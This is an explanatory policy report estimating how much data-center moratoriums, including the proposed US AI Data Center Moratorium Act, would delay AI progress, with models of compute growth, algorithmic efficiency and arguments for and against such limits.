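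It is harder to say whether the shortage made DeepSeek more efficient overall, because the answer depends heavily on which earlier model V3 is compared with. At Ho and colleagues' central rate, a new model should have needed about half as much computing as Llama 3.1 after five months, so V3 was far ahead of the trend. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. V3 used about a sixth of that 21 months later, when the trend would predict less than a twentieth. V3 was the better model, which accounts for some of the difference. Dario Amodei, who runs a competitor and supports export controls, argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly where the existing trend in costs would put it.

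DeepSeek has not treated efficiency as a full substitute for computing power. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. The often-quoted $5.6 million cost of V3 covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, a later model, DeepSeek said the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. The company planned to use more.

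Other Chinese developers made similar choices. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than V3.

Some of the savings may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model directly with reinforcement learning, and it solved 47% of the problems on a mathematics competition. A model of the same size trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's much larger R1 solved 73%. In an older example cited by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

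OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later said it had not done so deliberately, but that web pages in its training data contained answers written by those models. Outsiders can't tell how much these answers helped. If they helped a lot, V3 is a poor guide to what leading developers could do under a power limit, because those developers would have no stronger model to learn from. They could still distill their largest models into ones that need less computing to serve users, leaving more for research.

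Chinese developers are short of chips but have plenty of electricity, so they can make up for some of the shortage by running less efficient chips. An American company short of power would have to do the opposite and replace older chips with ones that use less electricity per calculation.

### Whether better algorithms need more computing

Algorithmic progress may slow if computing stops growing. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and some methods work much better in large training runs than in small ones.

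Gundlach and colleagues studied the second problem. An earlier analysis had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, the researchers removed modern improvements from small models and measured how much more training compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times they would have predicted by multiplying the separate effects.

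They then trained models of different sizes to compare the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. At one level of performance, it needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM, and at a more demanding level 29 times less. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, where the trend for notable models stood in 2023, the early transformer's advantage reached 352 times. A better balance between model size and data added a factor of 3.7, and improvements that helped equally at every scale added 2.6:

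352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. For a small training run of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the decade might be only 20-fold, which is less than the improvement in hardware. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing, including energy constraints, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Researchers might also overlook a valuable method if they could test it only on small models.

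The extrapolation is a weak point because the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the runs the researchers applied the results to. The study also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of progress, and does not test the effect of better data.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that some methods need scale but thinks this has little effect on recent estimates of efficiency gains. Training compute grew enormously over a decade, so a method discovered early could become much more valuable. AI companies probably measure progress over months or a year, when compute grows much less. In his invented example, a company triples its training compute in a year, from 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Matching the new model with the old methods would take 10^26 FLOP, which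 suggests that the new methods are 3.3 times as efficient. If the company tested both sets of methods at the old scale, the gain would be 2.5 times. Progress without more compute would then be somewhat slower, but still fast. Davidson wants companies to publish real figures for this comparison.

A limit on new data centers would make methods that need even larger training runs harder to find and use, but the leading developers already train at large scale and would keep the methods they have. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that the most important advances tended to depend on large-scale computing, but that some did not. It predicts that research will shift toward advances that don't if hardware stops improving or becomes scarce. That shift would be induced innovation, although the resulting ideas might be less valuable.

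Evidence is also divided on how much software progress depends on computing power for experiments. Barnett studied 36 improvements and found that researchers had developed many of them with modest resources. But in a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli uses, halving research computing would slow software progress by about 27% with research labor unchanged. The model's exponents are assumed, so this figure only illustrates the effect if progress depends moderately on computing.

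METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's research in November 2026. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times) and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research, but Tadepalli calculates that the share falls below 50% after accounting for the extra computing Anthropic would have bought to make use of that help. Anthropic's computing budget was growing about fourfold a year, so the lack of a bottleneck is weak evidence of what would happen if that growth stopped.

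Algorithms would probably keep improving for some time under a power limit, especially through better data and ideas that researchers can test with little computing power. But the recent pace of improvement came while computing power was growing rapidly, and it would be optimistic to assume that companies could maintain it without that growth.

### Why efficiency may not reduce power demand

Efficiency gains can increase the total use of a resource by making it cheaper. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this in 1865, when more efficient steam engines had helped Britain burn more coal. Economists call it the rebound effect. For AI,

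power use = amount of computing ÷ computing per unit of power.

A 40% gain in chip efficiency reduces power use only if computing grows by less than 40%. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. With a 40% annual efficiency gain, that implies the power needed by each quarter's new chips grew about 1.8-fold a year. Epoch AI also found that between 2019 and 2025, the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year while their power needs doubled annually.

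These trends don't prove that efficiency caused the growth, since companies were also spending much more on AI. Savings on electricity alone should cause little rebound. If electricity is 16% of the cost of computing, chips that are 40% more energy-efficient reduce the total cost by only about 5%. But newer chips also do more computing per dollar, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a task. Together, these savings make many more uses of AI affordable, such as agents that work for hours.

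When the grid connection limits how much computing a site can do, the rebound can be close to 100%, because a company with more profitable work than it can run will use any power it saves to run more chips. If better cooling freed 50 MW at a full site, the company would use it for 50 MW of extra computing, and the site's demand on the grid would stay the same.

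## How lost capacity translates into slower AI progress

If a limit on data centers reduces computing capacity, developers reach each level of computing later. A simple model can convert the lost capacity into months of delay, but its results are illustrations rather than forecasts because some of its inputs are little better than guesses.

### From blocked capacity to months of delay

The model measures AI progress by effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. It assumes that:

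- physical computing grows 3.3-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for all AI chips since 2022, and so doubles about every seven months
- better algorithms and data add a further sixfold gain each year, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues
- data centers are the binding constraint, so losing 1% of their capacity means losing 1% of computing
- the blocked capacity would have been as useful for frontier AI as the rest
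- each doubling of effective compute adds the same amount of capability.

The first step is to subtract the capacity that developers build elsewhere:

net loss = capacity blocked × (1 − leakage).

Dividing the net loss by the capacity that would otherwise exist gives the lost fraction, f. If the loss happens once and growth then continues at its usual pace,

delay = T × log2(1 ÷ (1 − f)),

where T is the doubling time. The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to regain the lost capacity. After losing half, developers need one doubling, or seven months. After losing 20%, they need to grow by a factor of 1.25, which takes about 2.3 months.

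Algorithms also improve during those months, which makes up for part of the loss. At the assumed rates, effective compute grows about 20-fold a year, so developers would recover from a 20% loss in about 0.9 months. In general, the delay in effective compute is 40% of the delay in physical compute if algorithmic progress doesn't slow.

Lost capacity takes longer to regain when computing power is growing slowly. The computing power of new AI chips has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth in total capacity slowed to that rate, capacity would double every nine months and a 20% loss would take 2.9 months to regain. Growth could slow further even without new restrictions. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it. That would delay a trillion-dollar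 computing cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

### When growth slows for years

A lasting slowdown matters much more than a one-time loss. METR tracks AI agents by their time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) calculated that halving the time horizon once would delay agents that can do month-long tasks by only 0.6 years, because the horizon doubles every seven months. If each doubling took twice as long, the delay would be 4.8 years.

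For a lasting slowdown, the growth rates have to be added as logarithms, because physical computing and algorithmic gains multiply each other:

months needed for 12 months of normal progress = 12 × (ln 3.3 + ln 6) ÷ (ln p + ln a).

Here p and a are the yearly growth factors of physical computing and algorithms under the limit. Normally their logarithms are 1.19 and 1.79, which add up to 2.99 before rounding. Halving the first logarithm slows the growth of physical computing from 3.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, so 12 months of progress takes 12 × 2.99 ÷ 2.39, or about 15 months. If physical computing stops growing, the same progress takes 12 × 2.99 ÷ 1.79, or about 20 months.

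These results assume that algorithms improve just as quickly with less computing, which is optimistic because research also needs chips. The table therefore includes a case where half of algorithmic progress slows in proportion to the growth of computing. It also varies the normal rate of algorithmic progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, and 60-fold is MIRI's highest estimate of how quickly other developers catch up with the leaders.

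| Normal algorithmic progress per year | Computing growth halves | Computing growth stops | Growth halves, and half of algorithmic progress slows with it | Growth stops, and half of algorithmic progress stops with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 18 months | 33 months | 20 months | 65 months |
| 3.5-fold | 16 months | 23 months | 19 months | 47 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 20 months | 18 months | 40 months |
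| 60-fold | 14 months | 15 months | 17 months | 31 months |

If growth in computing stops completely, the delay depends more on how much algorithmic progress relies on computing than on how fast algorithms improve. At the sixfold rate, 12 months of progress takes 20 months if algorithmic progress is unaffected and 40 months if half of it stops. If growth in computing only halves, 12 months of progress takes between 14 and 20 months in every case.

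The closest published estimate is based on an even stronger link. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat computing for experiments as the only input to algorithmic research. Under that assumption, algorithms improve over time in proportion to the growth of computing. Halving that growth therefore also halves the growth of the time horizon, and 12 months of progress would take 24. When they allow for a growing research staff, the slowdown is about 45% instead of 50%, so the same progress would take about 22 months.

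Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same training methods. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families, though the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider this decisive because it comes from only two families.

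OpenAI's own spending projections imply that its computing will grow more slowly from about 2028. In the model, that slowdown would delay agents that complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and agents that succeed 80% of the time by seven years. If extra computing brings diminishing returns, as the leveling off suggests, the delays would be longer.

The model excludes the possibility that AI systems take over so much of the research that progress accelerates without more chips. METR's researchers expected limits on computing to slow progress in agents only somewhat, because companies would invest more in algorithms. They also expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once agents could handle tasks lasting tens of hours. Barnett's finding that researchers developed many improvements with modest resources also suggests that algorithmic progress depends less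 on computing than Whitfill and colleagues assume. If the growth of computing halves, a slowdown between the simple model's 15 months and Whitfill and colleagues' 24 months seems most plausible.

### Blocked projects and a moratorium in one state

Estimates of the capacity that opponents have blocked so far vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the capacity held up by bans at 2.3 GW, compared with 38 GW expected online in 2027. The discounted Data Center Watch figures for the first half of 2026 suggest a loss of up to 9 GW. The table compares both with the 38 GW, as if all the lost capacity would have opened by 2027. This exaggerates the delay, especially for the 9 GW, which developers would have built over several years.

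The table's moratorium estimate is based on a state that would otherwise receive 20% of the country's new AI computing over the next year. Texas is a reasonable example, since its sites should have roughly a fifth of the US capacity in Epoch AI's database by April 2028. If national computing would otherwise grow from 100 units to 330, the state would receive 46 of the 230 new units. Blocking all 46 for a year would reduce the national total by 14%.

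| Case | No leakage | 50% leakage | 80% leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects blocked so far, 2.3 GW | 0.6 months | 0.3 months | 0.1 months |
| Projects blocked so far, 9 GW | 2.7 months | 1.3 months | 0.5 months |
| One-year moratorium in one state | 1.5 months | 0.7 months | 0.3 months |

These are delays in physical compute. If algorithms keep improving at their usual pace, the delays in effective compute are 40% as long. The longest delay falls from 2.7 months to about 1.1 months, and most of the others fall to less than two weeks.

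Leakage from a single state is probably high. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites this as a reason for national action, noting that some developers have responded to local moratoriums by moving to neighboring districts with weaker protections. But projects that move may open later, so the 80% column reflects a state moratorium's lasting effect better than its first-year effect.

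The moratorium figures also assume that the state stops projects already under construction. If it lets them continue, as New York's pause on new permits largely does, the delay in the first year would be close to zero.

### A national halt that spares sites under construction

A national halt on new construction would have little effect at first, because the sites due to open in the next year or two are already under way. The US sites in Epoch AI's mid-2026 schedule had about 7 million H100-equivalents in June 2026 and were due to have 13 million by June 2027 and 26 million by April 2028. All of these sites were already in the database in mid-2026, so a halt on new starts in December 2026 would probably spare nearly all of this growth. The size of the largest single site would also keep increasing. Colossus 2 now has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta's Hyperion campus was due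 to reach 3.7 million in January 2028.

Some of these dates will slip. Meta's Prometheus campus was scheduled to reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in October 2026 but had only 770,000 at the end of November. Colossus 2, however, has grown beyond its scheduled 1.1 million.

The scheduled sites alone would not sustain 3.3-fold annual growth in computing, since their combined capacity less than doubles in the first 12 months. But the list is incomplete. It included no future capacity for five OpenAI campuses that Epoch AI was already tracking, and even in September 2026 the database covered only about 44% of the world's AI computing.

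If the pipeline sustains the normal growth rate of computing for 18 months after the halt, growth would probably not stop completely after that. Companies could replace old chips at existing sites, which might increase computing by up to 1.4-fold a year on the same power, and they could build abroad. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI computing sold since 2022 ended up in the United States, so more than a quarter was already elsewhere. The table shows how far effective compute would fall behind if growth halved or stopped after 18 months.

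| Time since the halt | Growth halves, algorithms unaffected | Growth halves, half of algorithmic progress slows | Growth stops, algorithms unaffected | Growth stops, half of algorithmic progress stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 years | 1 month | 2 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 3 years | 4 months | 6 months | 7 months | 13 months |
| 4 years | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 21 months |

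If the pipeline lasted only 12 months, the delays from the second year onward would be 1 to 4 months longer. A halt that also stopped sites under construction would eliminate the 18 months of normal growth, and effective compute would be 2 to 8 months behind after the first year.

The timing also depends on what the halt covers. If officials stopped issuing permits but let developers with permits start building, the pipeline would last longer. It could last longer still if old grid contracts remained valid, as they did in Ireland.

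### What the model leaves out

The effects would differ between companies. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, doubling about every six months, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. At that pace, OpenAI would regain a 20% loss in 1.9 months, while a developer whose computing power doubled once a year would need 3.9 months. The leading companies could also outbid smaller ones for the remaining chips, so a 20% national loss might reduce their computing power by much less than 20%. But a company that had planned to put much of its computing power at one blocked campus could lose far more than the average.

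Computing could also jump when the limit ends. If physical computing stopped growing for a year, it would end the year 12 months behind, at about 30% of the level it would otherwise have reached, and effective compute would be about 5 months behind. If companies spent that year stockpiling chips and preparing land and power, they could close much of the gap soon after the limit ended. They would also have a year of algorithmic improvements to use on the new chips, so capabilities could rise unusually fast.

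The link between effective compute and capability is also uncertain. Capabilities began improving faster in 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also found this acceleration in METR's time horizon. It came as yearly growth in the amount of new computing capacity fell from about sixfold to 2.5-fold, according to Epoch AI. A model based on steady growth rates could not have predicted the acceleration.

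Developers don't have a single reliable measure of capability either. Kaplan considers pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, useful for forecasting how strong the model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, so models with the same loss can differ in capability, as the three Claude Sonnet models did.

Forecasts of AI progress can also shift by more than most of the delays calculated here. In three months, one forecaster at the AI Futures Project made his median date for the full automation of coding more than a year earlier, moving it from late 2029 to mid-2028. Nearly all of the delays in the national halt table are shorter than that.

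## Arguments for and against limiting data centers to slow AI

Most limits on data centers aim to hold down electricity bills or protect water supplies and neighborhoods, but some people want to use them to slow AI. The most developed proposal is the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced on March 25, 2026. It would halt data center construction across the United States until Congress regulates AI.

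### What the Moratorium Act would stop

Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a site counts as an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 MW and either supplies at least 20 kW to a single rack or cools its hardware with liquid.

Inspectors could apply the 20 MW test without knowing what the chips were doing. It would exempt many conventional data centers, whose cabinets use about 10 kW each, but it could cover a scientific supercomputer or a liquid-cooled bitcoin mine. Connected sites under common control count as one, so a developer could not avoid the test by splitting a campus into 19 MW buildings.

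The bill would ban starting or continuing construction of AI data centers, and upgrading existing ones, from the day it became law. By contrast, most local moratoriums and Ireland's restrictions spared projects already under way. The ban on upgrades would probably also stop companies from replacing old racks with ones that hold newer chips, because the bill's definition of a data center includes its racks. At recent growth rates, a complete halt to new computing capacity would leave effective compute after one year about 5 to 8 months behind where it would otherwise have been.

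The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that required federal approval of AI products before their release, prevented job losses from AI and ensured that the public shares the industry's wealth. The laws would also have to ensure that future data centers created union jobs and did not raise electricity bills, harm the environment, take subsidies or go ahead without local consent. One of these laws would have to end the moratorium explicitly.

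If Congress agreed on safety testing but not on how to share wealth, the moratorium would therefore stay in place unless Congress repealed it. The safety condition requires federal approval only before a product is released, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without approval.

The Energy Department would report every quarter on each site's energy, water, emissions, noise, finances and jobs, and could inspect sites to check. The reports would not have to include the number of chips or the size of training runs, so they would help a site's neighbors more than a regulator trying to track frontier AI.

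### Whether the export ban would stop relocation

A ban on construction alone would encourage companies to build abroad. The Act therefore orders the Commerce Department to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without laws comparable to those Congress would have to pass. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez intend the export ban to stop a global race to build dangerous AI, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's Senate office.

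Probably no country has all of these laws, so at first the rule would cut off almost every country. Unlike the export rule of November 2026, it makes no exception for American companies, so Microsoft, for example, could not send new chips to its own data center in Malaysia.

The export ban would answer most of the objection that data centers would simply move abroad, at least for a few years. A frontier AI data center abroad needs chips that American companies design, and Huawei cannot make enough chips to replace them. Factories in Taiwan produce most of these American-designed chips, but US export rules already cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

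American companies could still rent computing power abroad, where more than a quarter of the AI computing sold since 2022 is already located. A country could also regain access to chips by passing comparable laws without halting its own construction, so foreign data centers might expand while American ones could not. In the longer term, other governments would have a strong reason to develop chips that don't need American technology.

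### From a construction ban to a superintelligence ban

The Senate sent the AI Data Center Moratorium Act to its Commerce Committee in March, according to the U.S. Senate's official print (2026). Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, according to her House office's announcement, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In July, Brookings reported that the bill had gained little support, especially among Republicans and among Democrats who feared losing ground to China.

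The politics shifted in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that a group of current and incoming House Democrats called on Congress to pass the bill on November 17. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also called for a moratorium that month, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). But the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and President Trump, who wants more data centers, could veto a new version.

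Sanders has meanwhile turned to regulating AI directly. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 FLOP or more until a new federal department had staff and clear rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

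Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reports that the superintelligence bill has not moved in committee but that Sanders plans to bring it back in January. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, expects the next political fight over AI to be about the risk to human survival. Sanders still supports the moratorium, and wrote after the midterms that most Americans wanted one and that Democrats "must deliver".

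### The case for limiting construction

Data centers are easier to regulate than most parts of AI development. Researchers can copy code in seconds, but a gigawatt campus takes a year or more to build and is visible from space. Some AI safety advocates, who want to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, think this visibility could also support an international agreement by letting countries check each other's sites.

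Supporters of limits can also start with powers that governments already have. A county doesn't need to define frontier AI or prove that a model is dangerous to refuse to rezone land for a data center. Limits also have broad public support. A Gallup poll cited in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) found that nearly half of Americans strongly oppose AI data centers in their area.

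Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) argues that local protests already form a diverse, nonpartisan movement against technology billionaires, with a moratorium as its most immediate demand. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that safety advocates raised the alarm before they had built a broad coalition, and that few people would rally behind a demand that each company pause only if all the others do.

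Some safety advocates want to ally with local opponents even though they doubt that a moratorium is good policy. One idea is to persuade a county that is writing a data center ban to add a clause against releasing untested AI models there. The county may have no power to enforce the clause, but debating it would make people think about what an "untested model" is. A ballot measure could raise the same question even if it failed.

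The value of a delay depends on how governments and researchers use it. The sponsors want to give Congress time to write rules, and researchers could use the time to find better ways to control advanced AI. A delay of 6 to 12 months might also leave some important decisions to the next president. But a company that lost its new data centers would not automatically do more safety research, and the Act does not require it to.

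The bill also quotes AI executives who favor slowing down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also made his support for slowing down conditional on what other countries do. A moratorium in the United States alone would not meet those conditions, although the export ban would put pressure on other countries to regulate.

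### What most opponents of data centers want

Most people who oppose data centers worry about bills, pollution and other local effects, and are not trying to slow AI. Even at the November press conference for the Moratorium Act, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine spoke about energy prices, the strain on the grid and pollution. Bernie Sanders had said in February that environmental concerns were not the only reason for a moratorium, according to *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, from his Senate office.

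An alliance between local opponents of data centers and people worried about superintelligence could break up if companies met the local demands. Hawley has cosponsored legislation that would require data centers to supply their own power so that they don't raise other customers' electricity bills. A campus with its own power plant and dry cooling could meet that requirement, use almost no water and still run as many chips. Moving a project to another state also satisfies the residents who opposed it, but does little to address concerns about superintelligence.

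Masley sees the backlash as a good opportunity to get more people thinking seriously about AI, but does not expect it to help safety by itself. He also argues that safety advocates should not spread the misleading statistics behind much of it. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that AI companies can overcome protests at sites that matter to them, accept losing many others, and benefit when the fight distracts people from larger issues. A national halt would be much harder for companies to withstand than a series of local defeats.

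### Existing chips and better algorithms

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, opposes a US data center ban even though it shares Sanders's fears. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that under a ban, companies would keep using their existing sites and spend more on algorithms. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model like GPT-2 has fallen from about $43,000 to about $73.

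That is a nearly 600-fold reduction in about seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Some of the reduction comes from cheaper and faster chips, which a ban on construction and upgrades would keep out of American data centers. Algorithms would still improve, so a moratorium would not stop AI, but it can slow it. The objection is much stronger against a moratorium meant as a permanent solution than against one meant as a temporary delay.

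Companies can also improve the software around a model without training a new one. If an AI agent completes a programming task half the time and an automatic test can recognize a correct program, two independent attempts raise the success rate to 75%. A construction ban cannot stop people from writing better tests, instructions and tools. But extra attempts also need computing power, so a shortage of chips would limit how widely companies could use them.

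Leahy and Alfour also expect companies to move abroad. Their argument applies to a ban on American construction alone. The Act's export clause would block much of that relocation, but it would not stop foreign developers that have their own chips.

### Whether China would gain

Leahy and Alfour call a US construction ban "unilateral disarmament". AI has military, scientific and economic uses, and they see no reason to expect China to stop building just because the United States does. A pause could also let slower developers catch up. If some of them released models for anyone to download, criminals and terrorists could gain capabilities that only a few companies had controlled.

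Supporters of a moratorium can reply that the export ban would cut off China's access to American chips, and that China's own chips are still scarce. Supporters can also cite Leahy and Alfour, who say that China has used the outputs of the best American models to train models that are nearly as strong. If so, slower progress in the United States would leave Chinese developers with weaker models to copy.

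The risk grows with the length of the halt. After a year, the United States would still have far more AI computing power than China. After several years, China could have enough domestic chips to overtake the United States. The moratorium has no end date, which makes this risk harder to dismiss.

ControlAI wants an international ban on superintelligence, enforced with inspections and penalties, that takes effect only once enough countries have joined. No country would have to stop alone, but companies would have no reason to slow down while governments negotiate. In the meantime, Leahy and Alfour would support a national ban on superintelligence itself, because they think no one who builds it could control it.

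### Partisanship and oversight

Some safety advocates fear that a moratorium would make AI safety look like a left-wing environmental cause. Opponents could then point to weak claims about data centers' water use to discredit the case for regulating dangerous models. AI companies and their investors would also lobby heavily against a moratorium, and Congress might soon repeal it.

Many Republicans also oppose data centers. Spotlight PA (2026) cites a survey in which 53% of conservative Republicans and 44% of moderate Republicans opposed local data centers. Republican Senator Josh Hawley supports a national moratorium, and Brookings notes that Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, has supported one in her state. But the economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that a coalition "demanding accountability" is different from one that would halt construction nationally. Limits on data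 centers are harder to separate from environmentalism than from party politics, since many supporters themselves emphasize energy and pollution.

Another objection is that stopping construction does not produce good rules. Brookings argues that moratoriums do not slow projects already under way and need to come with better data, transparency and cooperation between officials, companies and residents. This is a fair criticism of many local pauses, but the Moratorium Act would stop projects under way and require public reports. Congress would still have to write the rules on AI.

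Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls a moratorium a strategic blunder for the left that would probably concentrate wealth further. Scarcity could have this effect, because existing data centers would become more valuable and the richest AI companies could outbid smaller ones for them. The Act would require Congress to share the industry's wealth before construction resumed, but the owners of existing sites could profit until Congress agreed.

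### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is computing power that developers could use for AI but have not yet used. If companies stockpiled chips, prepared sites and improved their algorithms during a pause, AI could advance faster afterward than society or safety researchers could handle.

If a one-year freeze on computing left effective compute about 5 months behind where it would otherwise have been, and companies then caught up completely within six months, effective compute would grow about 15-fold in those six months, compared with 4.4-fold normally. Growth of 15-fold would ordinarily take almost 11 months.

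Even then, AI would be no more advanced than it would have been without the pause, unless the shortage led companies to discoveries they would otherwise have missed. The main danger of an overhang is that people would have less time to notice and respond to each improvement. An abrupt jump could undo much of the benefit of a delay, especially if safety researchers need to study each generation of models before the next one arrives.

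The jump in this example would also be hard to achieve. Companies would have to increase their computing sixfold in six months and have buildings and power for all the new chips. A construction ban would prevent them from completing those buildings in advance, and fitting out a building takes about five months even after it has a roof. A rule that let companies finish their data centers but not turn them on would create a much larger overhang.

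Stockpiling chips is also expensive. If the servers and networking for a 1 GW site last five years, each year in storage wastes about $5 billion. Newer chips would also make the stored ones less competitive. Companies might accept these losses for a few months if they knew when the pause would end, but under the Moratorium Act they would not know. Chipmakers that had lost most of their customers at home and abroad would probably cut production.

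A large overhang is therefore most likely after a short pause with a fixed end date, especially if factories keep making chips and developers can prepare their sites. It is least likely after a long halt that also reduces chip production. Regulators could reduce the risk further by allowing a limited amount of new capacity each year. The Act does not provide for this, but its requirements for local consent, environmental protection and union labor would slow the restart.

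### Which tools target frontier AI

Five leading developers had about 30% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. A limit that affected all AI computing equally would therefore block more than twice as much computing elsewhere as at these frontier developers. The table compares the main tools.

| Tool | How well it targets frontier AI | Main ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Local bans | Poorly, since they often cover ordinary data centers too | Build elsewhere |
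| Power and water rules | Poorly, since they depend on the resources a site uses | On-site power, dry cooling |
| National halt on AI data centers | Partly, since it also blocks other AI services | Existing chips, better algorithms, sites abroad |
| Limits on chip sales | Partly, since many customers use the same chips | Existing chips, smuggling, foreign chips |
| Limits on training runs | Closely, if the threshold stays current | Better algorithms, hidden runs |
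| Limits on computing for AI research | Closely | Misreporting what chips are doing |

A site's size is a rough guide to what it can train. A site just below the Moratorium Act's 20 MW limit could power about 11,000 H100s, which at 40% utilization could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in less than a month. The "at scale" test might still cover such a site, but only if regulators knew how its owner was using it.

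Limits on training runs are more precise but can quickly become outdated. The 10^25 FLOP threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill would cover GPT-4, from 2023, but not DeepSeek-V3, a better model trained with about a third of that much computing. Hawley's 2025 bill would require federal testing of systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. That threshold would exclude most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a developer can match a 10^26 FLOP model with a tenth of the computing after about 15 months.

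Lawmakers could regulate what a model can do instead of limiting data centers. Sanders and Casar's bill would outlaw systems with any of six traits that could lead to superintelligence, including the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would ban AI that companies already use, since its sponsors say today's models can automate AI research. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Such a rule would most directly target the danger its supporters fear, but regulators would have to define recursive self-improvement and test for it.

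To enforce limits on training runs or research, inspectors would also need to know where the chips are. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 40 MW for 100 days, and from outside, a data center doing one can look much like a data center serving customers. A register of large sites and their chips would show inspectors where to look without stopping construction. It could also help enforce the kind of treaty ControlAI wants, under which countries would monitor one another's computing.
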